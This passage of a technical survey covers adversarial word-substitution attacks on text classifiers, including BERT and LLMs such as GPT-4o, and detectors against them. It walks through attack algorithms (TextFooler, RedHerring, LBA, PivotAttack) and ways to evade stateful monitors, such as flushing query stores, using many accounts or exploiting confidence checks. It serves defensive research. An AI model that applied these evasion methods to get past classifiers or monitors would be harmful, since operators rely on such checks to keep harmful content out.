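Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on adversarial texts that Yoo, Jang and colleagues had released. The texts came from AG News, IMDB and Yelp, and the classifier under attack was BERT. The table gives the percentage of altered AG News texts that each detector flagged at a false positive rate of 10%, and the time it took to check 2,444 texts. GradMask masks the words with the largest gradients and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes.

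| Detector | What it needs | TextFooler | Stricter TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | a language model | 69.5 | 31.4 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 123 |
| FGWS | word frequencies, 2 queries | 82.4 | 64.1 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 78 |
| RDE | model internals, training data | 95.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 64 |
| GradMask | gradients | 95.4 | 99.0 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 168 |
| WDR | attack samples, 1 query per word | 96.5 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 384 |
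| RTD-Guard | ELECTRA, 2 queries | 97.5 | 100 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 35 |

Classifying the same texts without a detector took 8.9 seconds. WDR took 43 times as long, which matches the 43 words in an average AG News text.

RTD-Guard had the best results in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was the stricter TextFooler on IMDB, where RTD-Guard flagged 96.3% of the altered reviews and RDE flagged 98.7%. RTD-Guard's advantage over the better of the other detectors was small for TextFooler but larger for PWWS and BAE.

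The discriminator probably contributes most to the method's success, since deleting the suspicious tokens or replacing them with other plausible words worked nearly as well as masking them. Gradients are less reliable for choosing which tokens to mask because they pick out the words that matter most to the prediction. In an altered text these are often the substitutes, but in an ordinary review they are words like "excellent" or "dreadful", and masking several of them can change the prediction on an unaltered text. The discriminator picks out the words that look most out of place. In ordinary writing these are usually names and rare terms, and BERT can often classify the text without them.

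The tests of RTD-Guard left out SST-2, although the collection includes it and the older detectors performed poorly on it. Masking five tokens removes about a ninth of a typical AG News item but nearly a third of a 16-word review, so RTD-Guard may well raise more false alarms on short texts. It also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text.

Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. ELECTRA is public, so such an attacker could run the discriminator on their own computer and reject any substitute it flags. The check itself would take no extra queries, but it would leave fewer candidates and might make the attack fail more often.

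### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, measure how much the victim's representation of a text moves when they mask a word, whether or not the verdict changes. They average the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the tokens, which gives one embedding e(X) for the whole text. The method then has three stages:

1. It ranks the words by the size of the gradient of the model's error with respect to each word's embedding.
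2. It masks each of the top 20 words separately and calculates s(w) = 1 − cos(e(X), e(X∖w)), where X∖w is the text with w masked. A larger value means that the embedding has turned further from its original direction.
3. It gives the importance and sensitivity of these words, in the order in which they occur in the text, to a small recurrent network that labels the text as harmless or adversarial.

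The average sensitivity was 0.014 for harmless texts and 0.028 for adversarial ones. Choosing the 20 words at random gave almost the same ratio, 1.88 instead of 1.93, so an altered text seems unstable throughout, not just at its most important words.

The choice of words still made a large difference to detection. Tuck and Verma tested GPS on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, as victims. For each combination of dataset, victim and attack, they trained GPS on 5,000 texts, half of them adversarial, and tested it on 1,000. They compared it with TextShield, which combines several gradient-based measures of word importance, and with a detector that tests how sharply the model's error rises near the text. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three datasets and two victims, where guessing would score 50%.

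| Detector | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug (misspellings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, words ranked by gradient | 89.4 | 83.2 | 92.9 |
| GPS, random words | 78.3 | 71.0 | 83.4 |
| TextShield | 86.1 | 81.0 | 85.4 |
| Sharpness | 87.0 | 85.1 | 84.9 |

The random version lost 11 points on TextFooler even though its average sensitivities differed just as much. It also gave every chosen word the same value instead of a real importance score, which may explain part of the drop.

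Tuck and Verma say that GPS achieves over 85% accuracy, which is true of its average results against TextFooler and DeepWordBug. Against BERT-Attack, it fell short of that figure in five of the six combinations of dataset and model, and it reached only 75.5% on IMDB with DeBERTa. The sharpness detector did slightly better than GPS against BERT-Attack on average.

GPS transferred well between some attacks. After training on BERT-Attack's texts, it had an F1 score of 87.5% on TextFooler's. But after training on DeepWordBug's misspellings, it scored only 64.9% on BERT-Attack's texts, compared with 94.3% on further misspellings. An operator who trains it on the wrong samples could therefore miss many attacks.

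RTD-Guard looks more accurate than GPS on the datasets used to test both. Flagging 97.5% of TextFooler's AG News texts and 10% of harmless ones would give an accuracy of about 94% on a balanced test, while GPS reached 88% to 89%. This comparison is approximate because the victim models differed. GPS requires attack samples and access to the model's internals. However, it can save time by masking fewer words, and it kept over 98% of its performance when masking five words instead of 50.

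### Naming the attack

Different attacks leave different traces, so a detector might also be able to identify which attack produced a text. To test this, Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, built a dataset of 1,539,881 successful adversarial texts. They ran twelve attacks from two public libraries against three models of similar size, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, using three datasets for sentiment and three for abuse detection. Some of the attacks replace words and others change letters. For abuse detection they altered only toxic comments, because few attackers would want a harmless comment to be classified as abusive.

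Xie and colleagues' detector uses features of the text itself, such as its length and unusual characters, along with the probability a language model assigns to each word and the victim classifier's internal responses. It distinguished altered texts from clean ones with 84% to 97% accuracy, depending on the dataset and victim. When it also had to name the attack, it was right 45% to 71% of the time. Random guessing would be right 8.33% of the time, because there were twelve possible answers (clean text and eleven attacks, counting two versions of TextBugger as one).

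Knowing which attack produced a text could help an operator investigate. If many accounts post texts altered by the same program, one person may be controlling them. Xie and colleagues expect that identifying the attack would be easier from a group of related texts than from one, but they did not test this.

The better version of the detector separated clean texts from attacks that were missing from its training data with an average accuracy of 86%, though results ranged from 66% to 98%. The detector also needed separate training for each dataset, so an operator could not simply apply one trained on film reviews to abusive comments.

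One example shows a limit to what any detector that inspects only the text can find. An attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which the classifier rightly labelled positive. The new sentence is ordinary English, so a detector can reasonably pass it as harmless, but doing so lowers its measured accuracy.

### Making the detector raise false alarms

An attacker can also try to make a detector useless. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website where a human moderator checks every text that the detector flags. The attack produces texts that the detector flags even though the classifier labels them correctly. Moderators who keep finding nothing wrong waste time and may learn to ignore the detector or switch it off, which can let ordinary attacks through.

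RedHerring ranks the words by importance, as TextFooler does. It then uses BERT to suggest words to insert beside the most important ones, and queries both the classifier and the detector with each suggestion. It keeps a word that makes the detector report an attack while the classifier's label stays correct. If there is none, it inserts the word that most raises the detector's score for an attack and moves on to the next position. In one film review, changing "feel fresh" to "feel more fresh" made WDR report an attack with a score of 0.80, while the classifier still gave the correct label a score of 0.93.

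Rusert tested this against FGWS, WDR and UAPAD. UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to a text's representation and flags the text if the classifier's prediction changes. Detection accuracy here is the share of texts that the detector passes as harmless. The table shows its drop in percentage points, averaged over three classifiers for each dataset.

| Dataset | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 26.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 |
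| IMDB | 20.3 | 71.2 | 20.5 |
| MR | 53.5 | 70.1 | 48.9 |
| SST-2 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 41.3 |

The drops ranged from 20 to 71 points. With RoBERTa as the classifier on IMDB, FGWS passed 92.1% of the reviews before the attack and 21.6% after it. The classifiers' own accuracy stayed the same or rose, because RedHerring avoids words that would cause a wrong label.

The detectors were already unreliable on short texts before the attack. WDR flagged between 23% and 45% of the unaltered MR reviews, depending on the classifier, and that many false alarms might have frustrated moderators.

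It is debatable whether these alarms are false, because the detector is meant to find altered texts and these texts had been altered. Rusert counts them as errors because the classifier still labels the texts correctly, so a moderator sees no reason for the alarm. In a small study, three people saw each text with both systems' verdicts and judged whether it was under attack. Their majority view matched the detector's for 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 41% of RedHerring texts. The study does not show whether moderators would stop using a detector over time.

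RedHerring also assumes that the attacker can see the detector's scores. Someone posting on a website would rarely see them, but might be able to prepare texts using their own copy of a published detector.

Rusert proposes a defence called the confidence check, which treats a flagged text as harmless if the classifier's score for its predicted class is above a limit C. An ordinary attack usually leaves the classifier with low confidence, but RedHerring does not have to lower that confidence. With C at about 0.9, the accuracy of FGWS on RedHerring's AG News texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the share of PWWS texts it flagged fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

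The check also gives ordinary attackers an obvious way to evade the detector. They can keep replacing words until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong class, and the system will then discard any alarm. The adaptive attacker of Yoo, Jang and colleagues did something close to this and needed only about a quarter more queries. Rusert did not test the confidence check against such an attack. Retraining WDR on RedHerring's texts was a poor alternative, since a new round of the attack still reduced its accuracy on MR to between 12% and 16%.

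### The search behind the text

Tests of these detectors mostly use finished adversarial texts that fooled the victim, but such texts are a small part of what an operator receives during an attack. In the worked example with "The dull plot wastes a fine cast", the victim labelled 11 of the 14 queries correctly. One of them, "The plot wastes a fine cast", is a normal sentence, and there is no good reason to flag it on its own.

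A stateless detector therefore does little to stop the attacker from learning which words matter. It has one chance to flag the finished text, and an attacker who finds out that the text was flagged can try other synonyms. The detector checks the next version as a new text, even if it differs by only one word from a version flagged a minute earlier. A stateful detector would use that similarity as evidence.

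Inspecting single texts is still useful against an attacker who runs the whole search on a surrogate model, because the defender does not need to see the search queries.

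## Detecting an attack from the sequence of its queries

A stateful detector compares each new query with stored ones, so it can catch an attacker during the search. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The attack needs many queries.
2. These queries resemble one another.
3. Ordinary users' queries do not.
4. The defender can compare the queries in time to act.

An attack that needs only a few queries is over before the detector has much to compare. The detector also misses queries that differ widely and flags honest users who send near-copies. If the comparison is slow, the defender learns of the attack only after it has succeeded.

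*BufferSearch* (2023) attributes the high number of queries to two stages, ranking words and replacing them. In both stages, each query usually differs by one word from a text the attacker has already sent. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) found in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* that six of eight earlier attacks averaged over 700 queries per IMDB review. In their tests, TextFooler averaged only 107, a tenth of the number in Jin and colleagues' tests, and two attacks designed to save queries averaged fewer than 40.

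The defender may have very little time. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's image service then accepted up to 1,800 queries a minute from one user. At that rate, the 166 queries that TextFooler needs for a one-sentence review would take under six seconds, and the 1,134 it needs for an IMDB review would take about 38 seconds, so a nightly search of the logs could identify the account but not stop the attack.

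### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen and colleagues introduced this kind of detector for image classifiers. It handles each new image x as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, turns x into a list of 256 numbers, E(x).
2. The detector finds the k stored images from the same account whose encodings are closest to E(x). Call them x₁ to x_k.
3. It calculates the average distance, d(x) = (1/k) Σ |E(x) − E(x_i)|.
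4. It flags x if d(x) is below a threshold δ.

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images to give similar encodings to an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and to keep the encodings of different images at least a minimum distance apart. Comparing pixels directly would be simpler but could miss such copies, because rotating a picture slightly changes most of its pixels. Encodings also take up less space than images, and the operator does not have to keep customers' pictures.

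The detector averages over k = 50 neighbours. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces an attacker to make the queries more different from one another. Beyond about 50 neighbours, the gain was small. A large k also has a disadvantage, because the detector cannot flag anything until it has stored k queries.

They set δ to the value that would flag 0.1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which they treated as ordinary queries. These photographs show different objects, but a real customer might upload ten pictures of the same dog. The experiment therefore assumed that ordinary queries differ from one another and did not test that assumption on real traffic.

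Chen and colleagues then ran two hard-label attacks against the detector. One averaged 325,200 queries and 6,377 detections per image, and the other averaged 14,720 queries and 288 detections. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries. This is close to the maximum rate, because the detector deletes the account's stored queries after each detection and needs 50 new ones before it can flag another. If the operator closes the account after each detection, an attacker needs hundreds of accounts to alter one image.

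### Comparing hashes across all users

*Blacklight* replaces the encoder with hashes and compares each query with those of every user. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that looks random, and with a one-way hash nobody can practically work back from the number to the data. The detector, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe, works in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
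2. It lays the values out in one long row and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for some datasets).
3. It keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags the image if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one pixel value affects only the runs that contain it, so two near-copies have almost the same fingerprint. The operator mixes a secret random value into the hashes to keep an attacker from predicting which runs the fingerprint will include.

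Blacklight's main advantage is speed. Li and colleagues found that comparing one large image directly with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead looks up each hash in a table that lists the earlier queries containing it. The lookup time stays roughly the same as the table grows, and comparing an image with 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds. A million fingerprints need about 2 GB of storage.

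They tested Blacklight against five attacks on each of four image datasets. It detected every attack, on average after two to seven queries, except for one slow attack that it caught after 19 to 48. They also compared it with the earlier detector on CIFAR-10:

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Whose queries it compares | one account's | all users' |
| Rule for flagging | small average distance to the 50 nearest | more than 25 of 50 hashes shared with one query |
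| Average queries before the first flag | 52–54 | 2–28 |
| Share of attack queries flagged (%) | 1.0–1.8 | 68.8–99.6 |
| Attack success if flagged queries get no answer (%) | 78–100 | 0 |

The earlier detector flags a low share of queries because it is designed to flag at most one in 51, or just under 2%, however well it recognises similar images. Chen and colleagues intended the attacker to lose an account with each flag, but the last row of the table assumes an attacker with plenty of accounts.

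Li and colleagues left text to future work, although this kind of fingerprint came from work on text, where programs use it to find plagiarism and spam. Fingerprints would be less precise for short texts. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 runs of 20 values, and changing one value affects at most 20 of them, or 0.7%. A 20-word review has 18 runs of three words, and changing one word can affect three of them, or 17%.

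### One store per account or one for everyone

Storing each account's queries separately is cheap. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer who sent Google's image service the maximum number of queries for 100 hours would fill 5.5 GB, which cost about 14 cents a month to store. Separate storage also reduces accidental matches, since the detector compares each customer's queries only with that customer's other queries. But the detector cannot connect queries that one attacker sends from several accounts.

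A shared store can connect them, but it also links queries from unrelated people who send the same text. If two customers submit the same press release to a sentiment classifier, a rule like Blacklight's, which requires only one close match, would flag the second customer. Requiring several matches would help, unless many customers submit the same release.

A shared store also receives far more queries. *AdvQDet* (2024), whose image detector compares each query with all earlier ones, lists storage and computation among its limitations. A detector can save time by closely examining only suspicious cases. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups similar text requests from different accounts and occasionally passes a suspicious group to a second, more thorough monitor. Most requests never reach the second monitor, so they take little longer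 than they would without the shared store. The system still helped when background traffic was a hundred times the attack traffic, but it worked much better when it was only ten times.

### How similar the queries of a text attack are

For text, a simple measure of similarity is the share of words that two queries have in common. If A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two queries, then

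overlap(A, B) = (words in both A and B) / (words in A or B or both)

The result is 1 if the queries use the same words and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose an attacker runs TextFooler on a 20-word review in which no word occurs twice, and no substitute is already in the review. These are the overlaps between some of the queries:

| Pair of queries | Words in both | Distinct words in total | Overlap |
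|---|---|---|---|
| The original and a version with one word deleted | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Two versions with different words deleted | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Two candidates for the same position | 19 | 21 | 0.90 |
| The last candidate for one position and the first for the next | 18 or 19 | 22 or 21 | 0.82 or 0.90 |
| The original and a version with four words replaced | 16 | 24 | 0.67 |

The overlap in the fourth row is 0.90 if the attack keeps the last candidate it tested and 0.82 if it keeps an earlier one.

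The last row shows why the detector should compare each query with all recent ones, not just the first. After four substitutions, a third of the distinct words in the original and altered reviews occur in only one of them, so a detector that stored only the original might no longer recognise the review. But the attack changes one word at a time, so the similarity between consecutive queries mostly stays near 0.90.

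Suppose the detector flags a query when at least five stored queries have an overlap of 0.85 or more with it. TextFooler first sends the original text, then versions of it with one word deleted. Its sixth query, the fifth of these versions, overlaps enough with the original and the previous four versions to be flagged. At that point, the attacker knows the importance of only four words. TextFooler needs 21 queries to classify the original and rank all 20 words, so the detector flags the attack before it tries any synonyms.

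If the operator let the attack continue, the rule would miss some later queries. When TextFooler moves on to a third word, its first candidate closely matches only one stored query, the version with the best two substitutions so far. Each candidate after that matches one more stored query than the last, so the rule first flags the fifth. On a one-sentence review, TextFooler tests roughly 43 candidates for each word it changes, so the rule would still flag most of its queries.

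The number of neighbours has to suit the length of the attack. With k = 50, as in the image detector, the earliest possible flag would come on the 51st query, almost a third of the way through an average attack on an MR review. The example attack on "The dull plot wastes a fine cast" took only 14 queries, so it would have finished before the detector could flag it.

The rule with five neighbours would also miss that example, because the review is so short. Two versions of a seven-word sentence with different words deleted have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, and two versions with different substitutes in the same position reach only 6/8, or 0.75. The operator would need a lower threshold for short texts, but two people are also more likely to write similar texts independently when the texts are short.

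Attacks on long texts are easier to detect because their queries overlap more. If all 215 words of an average IMDB review were distinct, two versions that each had a different word deleted would have an overlap of 0.99. TextFooler changes about 13 words in such a review, so its finished text would still have an overlap of 202/228, or 0.89, with the original. Real reviews repeat many words, which raises the overlap further, since deleting one "the" out of ten leaves the set of distinct words unchanged.

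Unrelated texts of this kind almost never reach the threshold. Two reviews of 20 distinct words each would have to share 19 to reach 0.85. False alarms would come from copied texts, standard messages and people editing their own drafts, which are all common in ordinary traffic.

An operator could compare queries with a sentence encoder instead of counting words. TextFooler already uses one to reject candidates that change the sentence too much, so most of its candidates should also score as similar under the operator's encoder. Li and colleagues argue similarly for images that an attacker cannot make the queries very different and still end up close to the original. Strictly, though, only the finished text has to stay close to the original, so an attacker who knows about the detector may send less similar queries along the way.

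### Other signs of a search

Besides similarity, a detector can use the changes from one query to the next. *Mind the Gap* proposes a detector that analyses these changes instead of the queries themselves. This should suit text well, because an attack might delete every word in turn and then try dozens of words in the same position. Someone revising a draft would also send similar versions, but would be unlikely to make changes in this pattern.

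The victim's scores also follow a pattern during an attack. While TextFooler tests replacements, the correct label's score for the best version of the text so far never rises. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) detects attacks by combining the similarity of the queries with how the returned scores change over time. On sequences that mixed harmless and attack queries, the method found all the attacks and had a false positive rate of 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier stateful detectors.

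A false positive rate of 42% is far above the 0.1% that Chen and colleagues set their threshold to produce. The two figures come from different tests, but the gap suggests that a stateful detector's false positive rate depends heavily on what the harmless queries look like.

### Stateful Query Analysis

*Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) is the main test of this approach on text attacks. It presents Stateful Query Analysis (SQA), a model that looks for suspiciously similar sequences of queries. SQA is meant to detect such a sequence, which the paper calls an adversarial scenario, before the attacker has a finished adversarial example. *Towards Attack-Resilient Natural Language Processing Systems* (Maghsoudimehrabani, 2024) describes SQA as a separate filter that works alongside an existing language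 model or classifier, so the operator does not have to retrain it.

Maghsoudimehrabani and colleagues report a detection rate of over 99.9% against several black-box attacks. This is believable, since even the simple overlap rule above would detect TextFooler on most texts of 20 words or more. The attacks of that period were not designed to hide how similar their queries were.

The detection rate alone does not show that SQA would be usable, because a filter that flagged every sequence would detect 100% of attacks. The paper's abstract gives no false positive rate and does not specify what ordinary traffic, if any, the tests included. The result therefore supports the premise that attack queries resemble one another, but does not show that this distinguishes them from ordinary queries. The abstract also does not name the attacks, give the number of queries SQA needed before it flagged one,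 or mention an attacker who knew about the filter.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) does report false positives, though for a related problem. Judging similar requests to a language model as a group stopped most unmodified iterative attacks, but it blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times as many as judging each request alone. The harmless requests came from real conversations, so this figure is more informative than one based on unrelated photographs.

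### What to do with a flagged query

The operator can refuse to answer a flagged query, close the account, slow the attacker down or return a misleading answer. These options differ in how much they hinder the attacker and any honest user whom the detector flags by mistake.

Li and colleagues prefer refusing to answer flagged queries, because an honest user loses only one answer to a false alarm and because it doesn't require knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Refusing works only if the detector flags most of the attack's queries, since the attacker can learn from the rest. The attacker can also infer from a refusal that something has gone wrong. On a forum, refusing to classify a post presumably means holding it back, which would annoy someone who had only corrected a typo.

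Closing the account is a much harsher penalty for an honest user, and Li and colleagues point out that attackers often have many accounts. It is also weaker against text attacks than against image attacks, because text attacks need fewer queries. With the rule of 50 neighbours, an average attack on an MR review would set off only about three detections, compared with 288 or more for the image attacks. With the rule of five neighbours, it might set off 28. Whether closing accounts deters attackers depends on what an account costs.

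The operator can also wait before closing the account. Chen and colleagues suggest this because an immediate ban shows the attacker which query triggered the detector. The attacker could then open many accounts, send several chosen images from each, and gradually learn how the detector measures similarity. They propose closing accounts only at fixed numbers of queries, each 10% higher than the one before, so that the attacker gains at most 10% more queries. A longer delay would be risky for text, since an attack flagged at the sixth query may succeed a few dozen queries later.

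**Slowing the attacker down.** If the detector keeps each query for a fixed time, an attacker must wait for old queries to expire to avoid being flagged. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the detector kept queries for 100 hours, an attack that would otherwise set off 97 detections would take over a year. By the same calculation, an attack on an MR review, which would otherwise set off three, would be delayed by only 12 or 13 days. That may be enough to stop someone spreading a rumour about today's news, but not someone posting an advertisement.

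If the detector instead keeps a fixed number of queries, the attacker can push the old ones out by sending unrelated ones. If it holds 10,000 queries and the attacker pays $1.50 per thousand, this costs about $15 each time. The total would be about $1,500 for the attack with 97 detections and $45 for the three detections for the review.

The operator could answer suspicious queries with wrong verdicts or scores, which could mislead the search without revealing that the operator has noticed it. Li and colleagues consider this but reject it in favour of refusal. The operator would have to do more computation, keep track of what it had told the attacker, and make sure that none of the false answers was useful. An honest user mistaken for an attacker would also receive a wrong answer without knowing it, which is worse than receiving none. If the classifier decides what a forum publishes, a false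 "harmless" verdict could let a harmful post through.

A milder version makes the classifier's answers less predictable. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, classify 100 random samples of a text, each containing 30% of it, and take a majority vote. Most samples contain few of the attacker's substitutions, so the vote is often correct even if the whole text would fool the classifier. On IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended copy of BERT, sampling words reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 19%.

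The defence worked even better when the attacker knew about it and used it during the search. TextFooler's success rate then fell to 6%, partly because the random samples made the feedback unreliable. The same text can receive a different score each time it is submitted, so the attacker cannot tell whether a small change came from the new word or from chance.

This protection requires up to 100 runs of the classifier per text instead of one. It also slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.8% when the samples consisted of words. An operator could limit both problems by using the protection only for flagged queries. Rusert and Srinivasan apply it to every text, so it also works against attacks that a stateful detector would miss.

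### Whether commercial services watch for attacks

Papers on text attacks often assume that services already monitor their queries. Rusert and Srinivasan write that a website could easily recognise hundreds of nearly identical queries as an attack, so they assume that the attacker works on a local copy of the classifier. Enhos and colleagues say that accounts making many queries often arouse suspicion, and name SQA and OpenAI as examples of systems that detect and disrupt such attacks. Neither paper tests whether a service detects these queries.

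Other evidence suggests that this kind of monitoring is uncommon. Sabolić and colleagues describe current defences around language models as primarily stateless, though they mention that some smaller classifiers keep a record of a user's requests. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call detecting threats after deployment "largely underexplored". TextBugger's success against four companies' sentiment classifiers in 2018 suggests that nothing interrupted most of its searches.

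A particular company may still be monitoring for these attacks without saying so, since describing a detector in public would help attackers avoid it. A service might also look for unusual numbers of queries without comparing their wording, but this would be a poor substitute because 166 queries are a lot for someone posting on a forum and very few for a business that classifies thousands of customer reviews a day.

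## How few queries an attack can manage

Stateful detection works only if an attack needs many queries. TextFooler does, but newer attacks need fewer because they either get more information from each answer or do most of their searching before they query the victim model.

### Searching with labels alone

Most hard-label attacks start from a heavily altered text that already fools the victim and work back towards the original. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack* (2023), describe a search of this kind:

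1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the verdict changes.
2. Put each original word back on its own and query the victim with the result. Then restore the words that can go back without correcting the verdict, starting with those that bring the text closest to its original meaning, and stop when the verdict would become correct again.
3. For each word that is still changed, look for a synonym closer to the original word that also fools the victim.
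4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the version closest in meaning to the original.

The third step would take the most queries if the attack tried every synonym. SSPAttack instead tries a few at random until one works, then tests only the synonyms near it.

The first step, which replaces words with random synonyms, decides whether the attack succeeds. It reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 85.0% to 1.0%, and the later steps only improved the text. Hard-label attacks that share this random start therefore have the same success rate, but they differ in how much of the original they restore before they run out of queries. SSPAttack changed an average of 7.7% of the words when it fooled Google's commercial classifier and 6.1% when it fooled Alibaba's.

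Attacks differ in how they improve the random start. HLBB (2020) uses a genetic algorithm, which needs many queries to maintain its population. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack (both 2022) treat substitutions as movements among word embeddings and use the returned labels to estimate which way to move. HQA-Attack (2024) estimates which positions matter and predicts a direction for each, so it doesn't have to test every synonym. Guo and colleagues object that all of these attacks settle one word before moving to the next, which can rule out good combinations early.

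### How LBA chooses its edits

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, begins with the same random start but can return to any word it has changed. At each step, it picks one of these positions at random, inserts a random synonym, and decides whether the new text is worth a query. It makes this decision on the attacker's own computer, using a score for each text:

π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x)

Here x is the original text and x′ the new one. A estimates how much the edited position contributes to fooling the victim. If f(j) is the number of times that position j has been among the changes in a successful text so far, then

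A(x′) = e^f(j) / Σ_t e^f(t)

Q measures quality as a weighted sum of sentence similarity (0.25), the reduction in the number of changed words (0.50), grammar (0.15) and perplexity (0.10). The perplexity term looks wrong as printed, because it rises as the text becomes less fluent, but it has the smallest weight.

LBA compares the scores of the new text and the current one, correcting for how similar each is to the original. The better the new text does, the more likely LBA is to send it to the victim. It sometimes sends a worse text, which helps it get out of dead ends. This is a version of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complex to calculate directly.

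LBA doesn't query the victim about texts it rejects, and it updates the counts in A after each answer it receives. In one test on MR, 28.8% of the texts that LBA accepted changed the verdict when it used both parts of the score, compared with 21.8% when it used only the quality score. It also changed a smaller share of words with both parts (14.0%) than with quality alone (16.6%) or A alone (19.6%).

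### Results under a fixed budget

Guo and colleagues gave every attack the same number of queries per text, including those for the random start. These are their results against BERT:

| Dataset | Queries allowed | TextFooler: success (%) | TextFooler: words changed (%) | Hard-label attacks: success (%) | LBA: words changed (%) | Four older hard-label attacks: words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
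| MR | 50 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 21.6–31.0 |
| MR | 100 | 51.9 | 13.9 | 93.6 | 12.4 | 16.2–27.2 |
| MR | 150 | 73.2 | 14.9 | 94.6 | 12.1 | 14.4–24.1 |
| AG News | 100 | 16.1 | 6.3 | 78.0 | 14.3 | 25.4–39.3 |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2 | 7.7 | 97.1 | 8.2 | 17.2–34.2 |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3 | 3.1 | 87.3 | 4.2 | 14.1–22.9 |

Hard-label attacks succeed more often than TextFooler, even though they have less information, because they use their queries differently. On an average MR review, TextFooler uses 21 of its 50 queries to classify the original and rank the words. The other 29 may not be enough to test the candidates for even one word, since there can be 50 of them. A hard-label attack changes many words at once and often fools the victim within a few queries. An attacker who sees the scores could do the same, so the 13.7% reflects TextFooler's method, not a limit on soft-label attacks in general.

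The random start makes success easy but degrades the text. With 50 queries, LBA changes about three words of a 20-word review, and the older hard-label attacks change four to six. Fewer attacks are valid than the success rate suggests, since GPT-4o gave only about two thirds of the MR reviews LBA altered their original label.

### Finding the words that hold a verdict in place

*PivotAttack* starts from the original text and searches for a small set of words that keeps the classifier's verdict the same. For a set of words S, let p_S be the probability that the verdict does not change when the attack hides other words at random but leaves S alone. The attack looks for the smallest set for which p_S is at least 0.85. In a six-word phrase from a film review, "great" was not enough on its own, but "great" and "character" together were.

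The attack builds the set one word at a time. To choose the next word, it has to estimate p_S for every possible addition, and each estimate takes several queries. This is a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate set is a machine, and each play is a query with some other words hidden. A play wins if the verdict stays the same.

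If a candidate has won a share p of its N plays, its true value could plausibly be any q for which

d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) < β/N

where β grows slowly as the search continues. The range of plausible values narrows with more plays. The algorithm saves queries by concentrating on candidates near the 0.85 threshold, because more plays of a clearly good or clearly bad candidate would not change the choice.

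With a budget of 100 queries, PivotAttack uses up to 80 to find the set of words, then replaces those words with near neighbours from counter-fitted embeddings. It gives up early on a text if hiding random words suggests that the classifier's prediction is too stable to change.

The bandit algorithm guarantees very little at the settings used in the experiments. They allow an error of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the guarantee holds with a probability of only 15%. The choice of words also matters less than the method's complexity suggests. When the attack used random words instead, its success rate against WordLSTM on MR fell only from 50.6% to 46.0%.

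Against BERT with 100 queries, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of MR reviews and 9.7% of Yelp reviews. These rates are lower than LBA's, but PivotAttack skips texts with too large a share of changed words, while LBA has no such limit. Test conditions can make a large difference. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, LeapAttack succeeded 93.6% of the time in the LBA tests and 37.6% in the PivotAttack tests.

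PivotAttack changed 5.9% of the words in the MR reviews it attacked successfully, or about one word each, since the reviews averaged 18 words. An attacker with 100 queries can therefore fool BERT on almost half of these reviews by changing one word, or on over 90% by changing two or three.

### Language models as victims

Both papers also attack language models used as classifiers. LBA could use up to 50 queries for an MR review and 200 for a Yelp review, and PivotAttack could use up to 100 for either.

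| Victim | Attack | MR: success (%) | MR: words changed (%) | Yelp: success (%) | Yelp: words changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | LBA | 89.6 | 14.9 | 63.1 | 12.9 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | LBA | 96.6 | 11.4 | 74.7 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | LBA | 71.7 | 19.8 | 50.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | PivotAttack | 62.2 | 4.8 | 39.8 | 0.6 |
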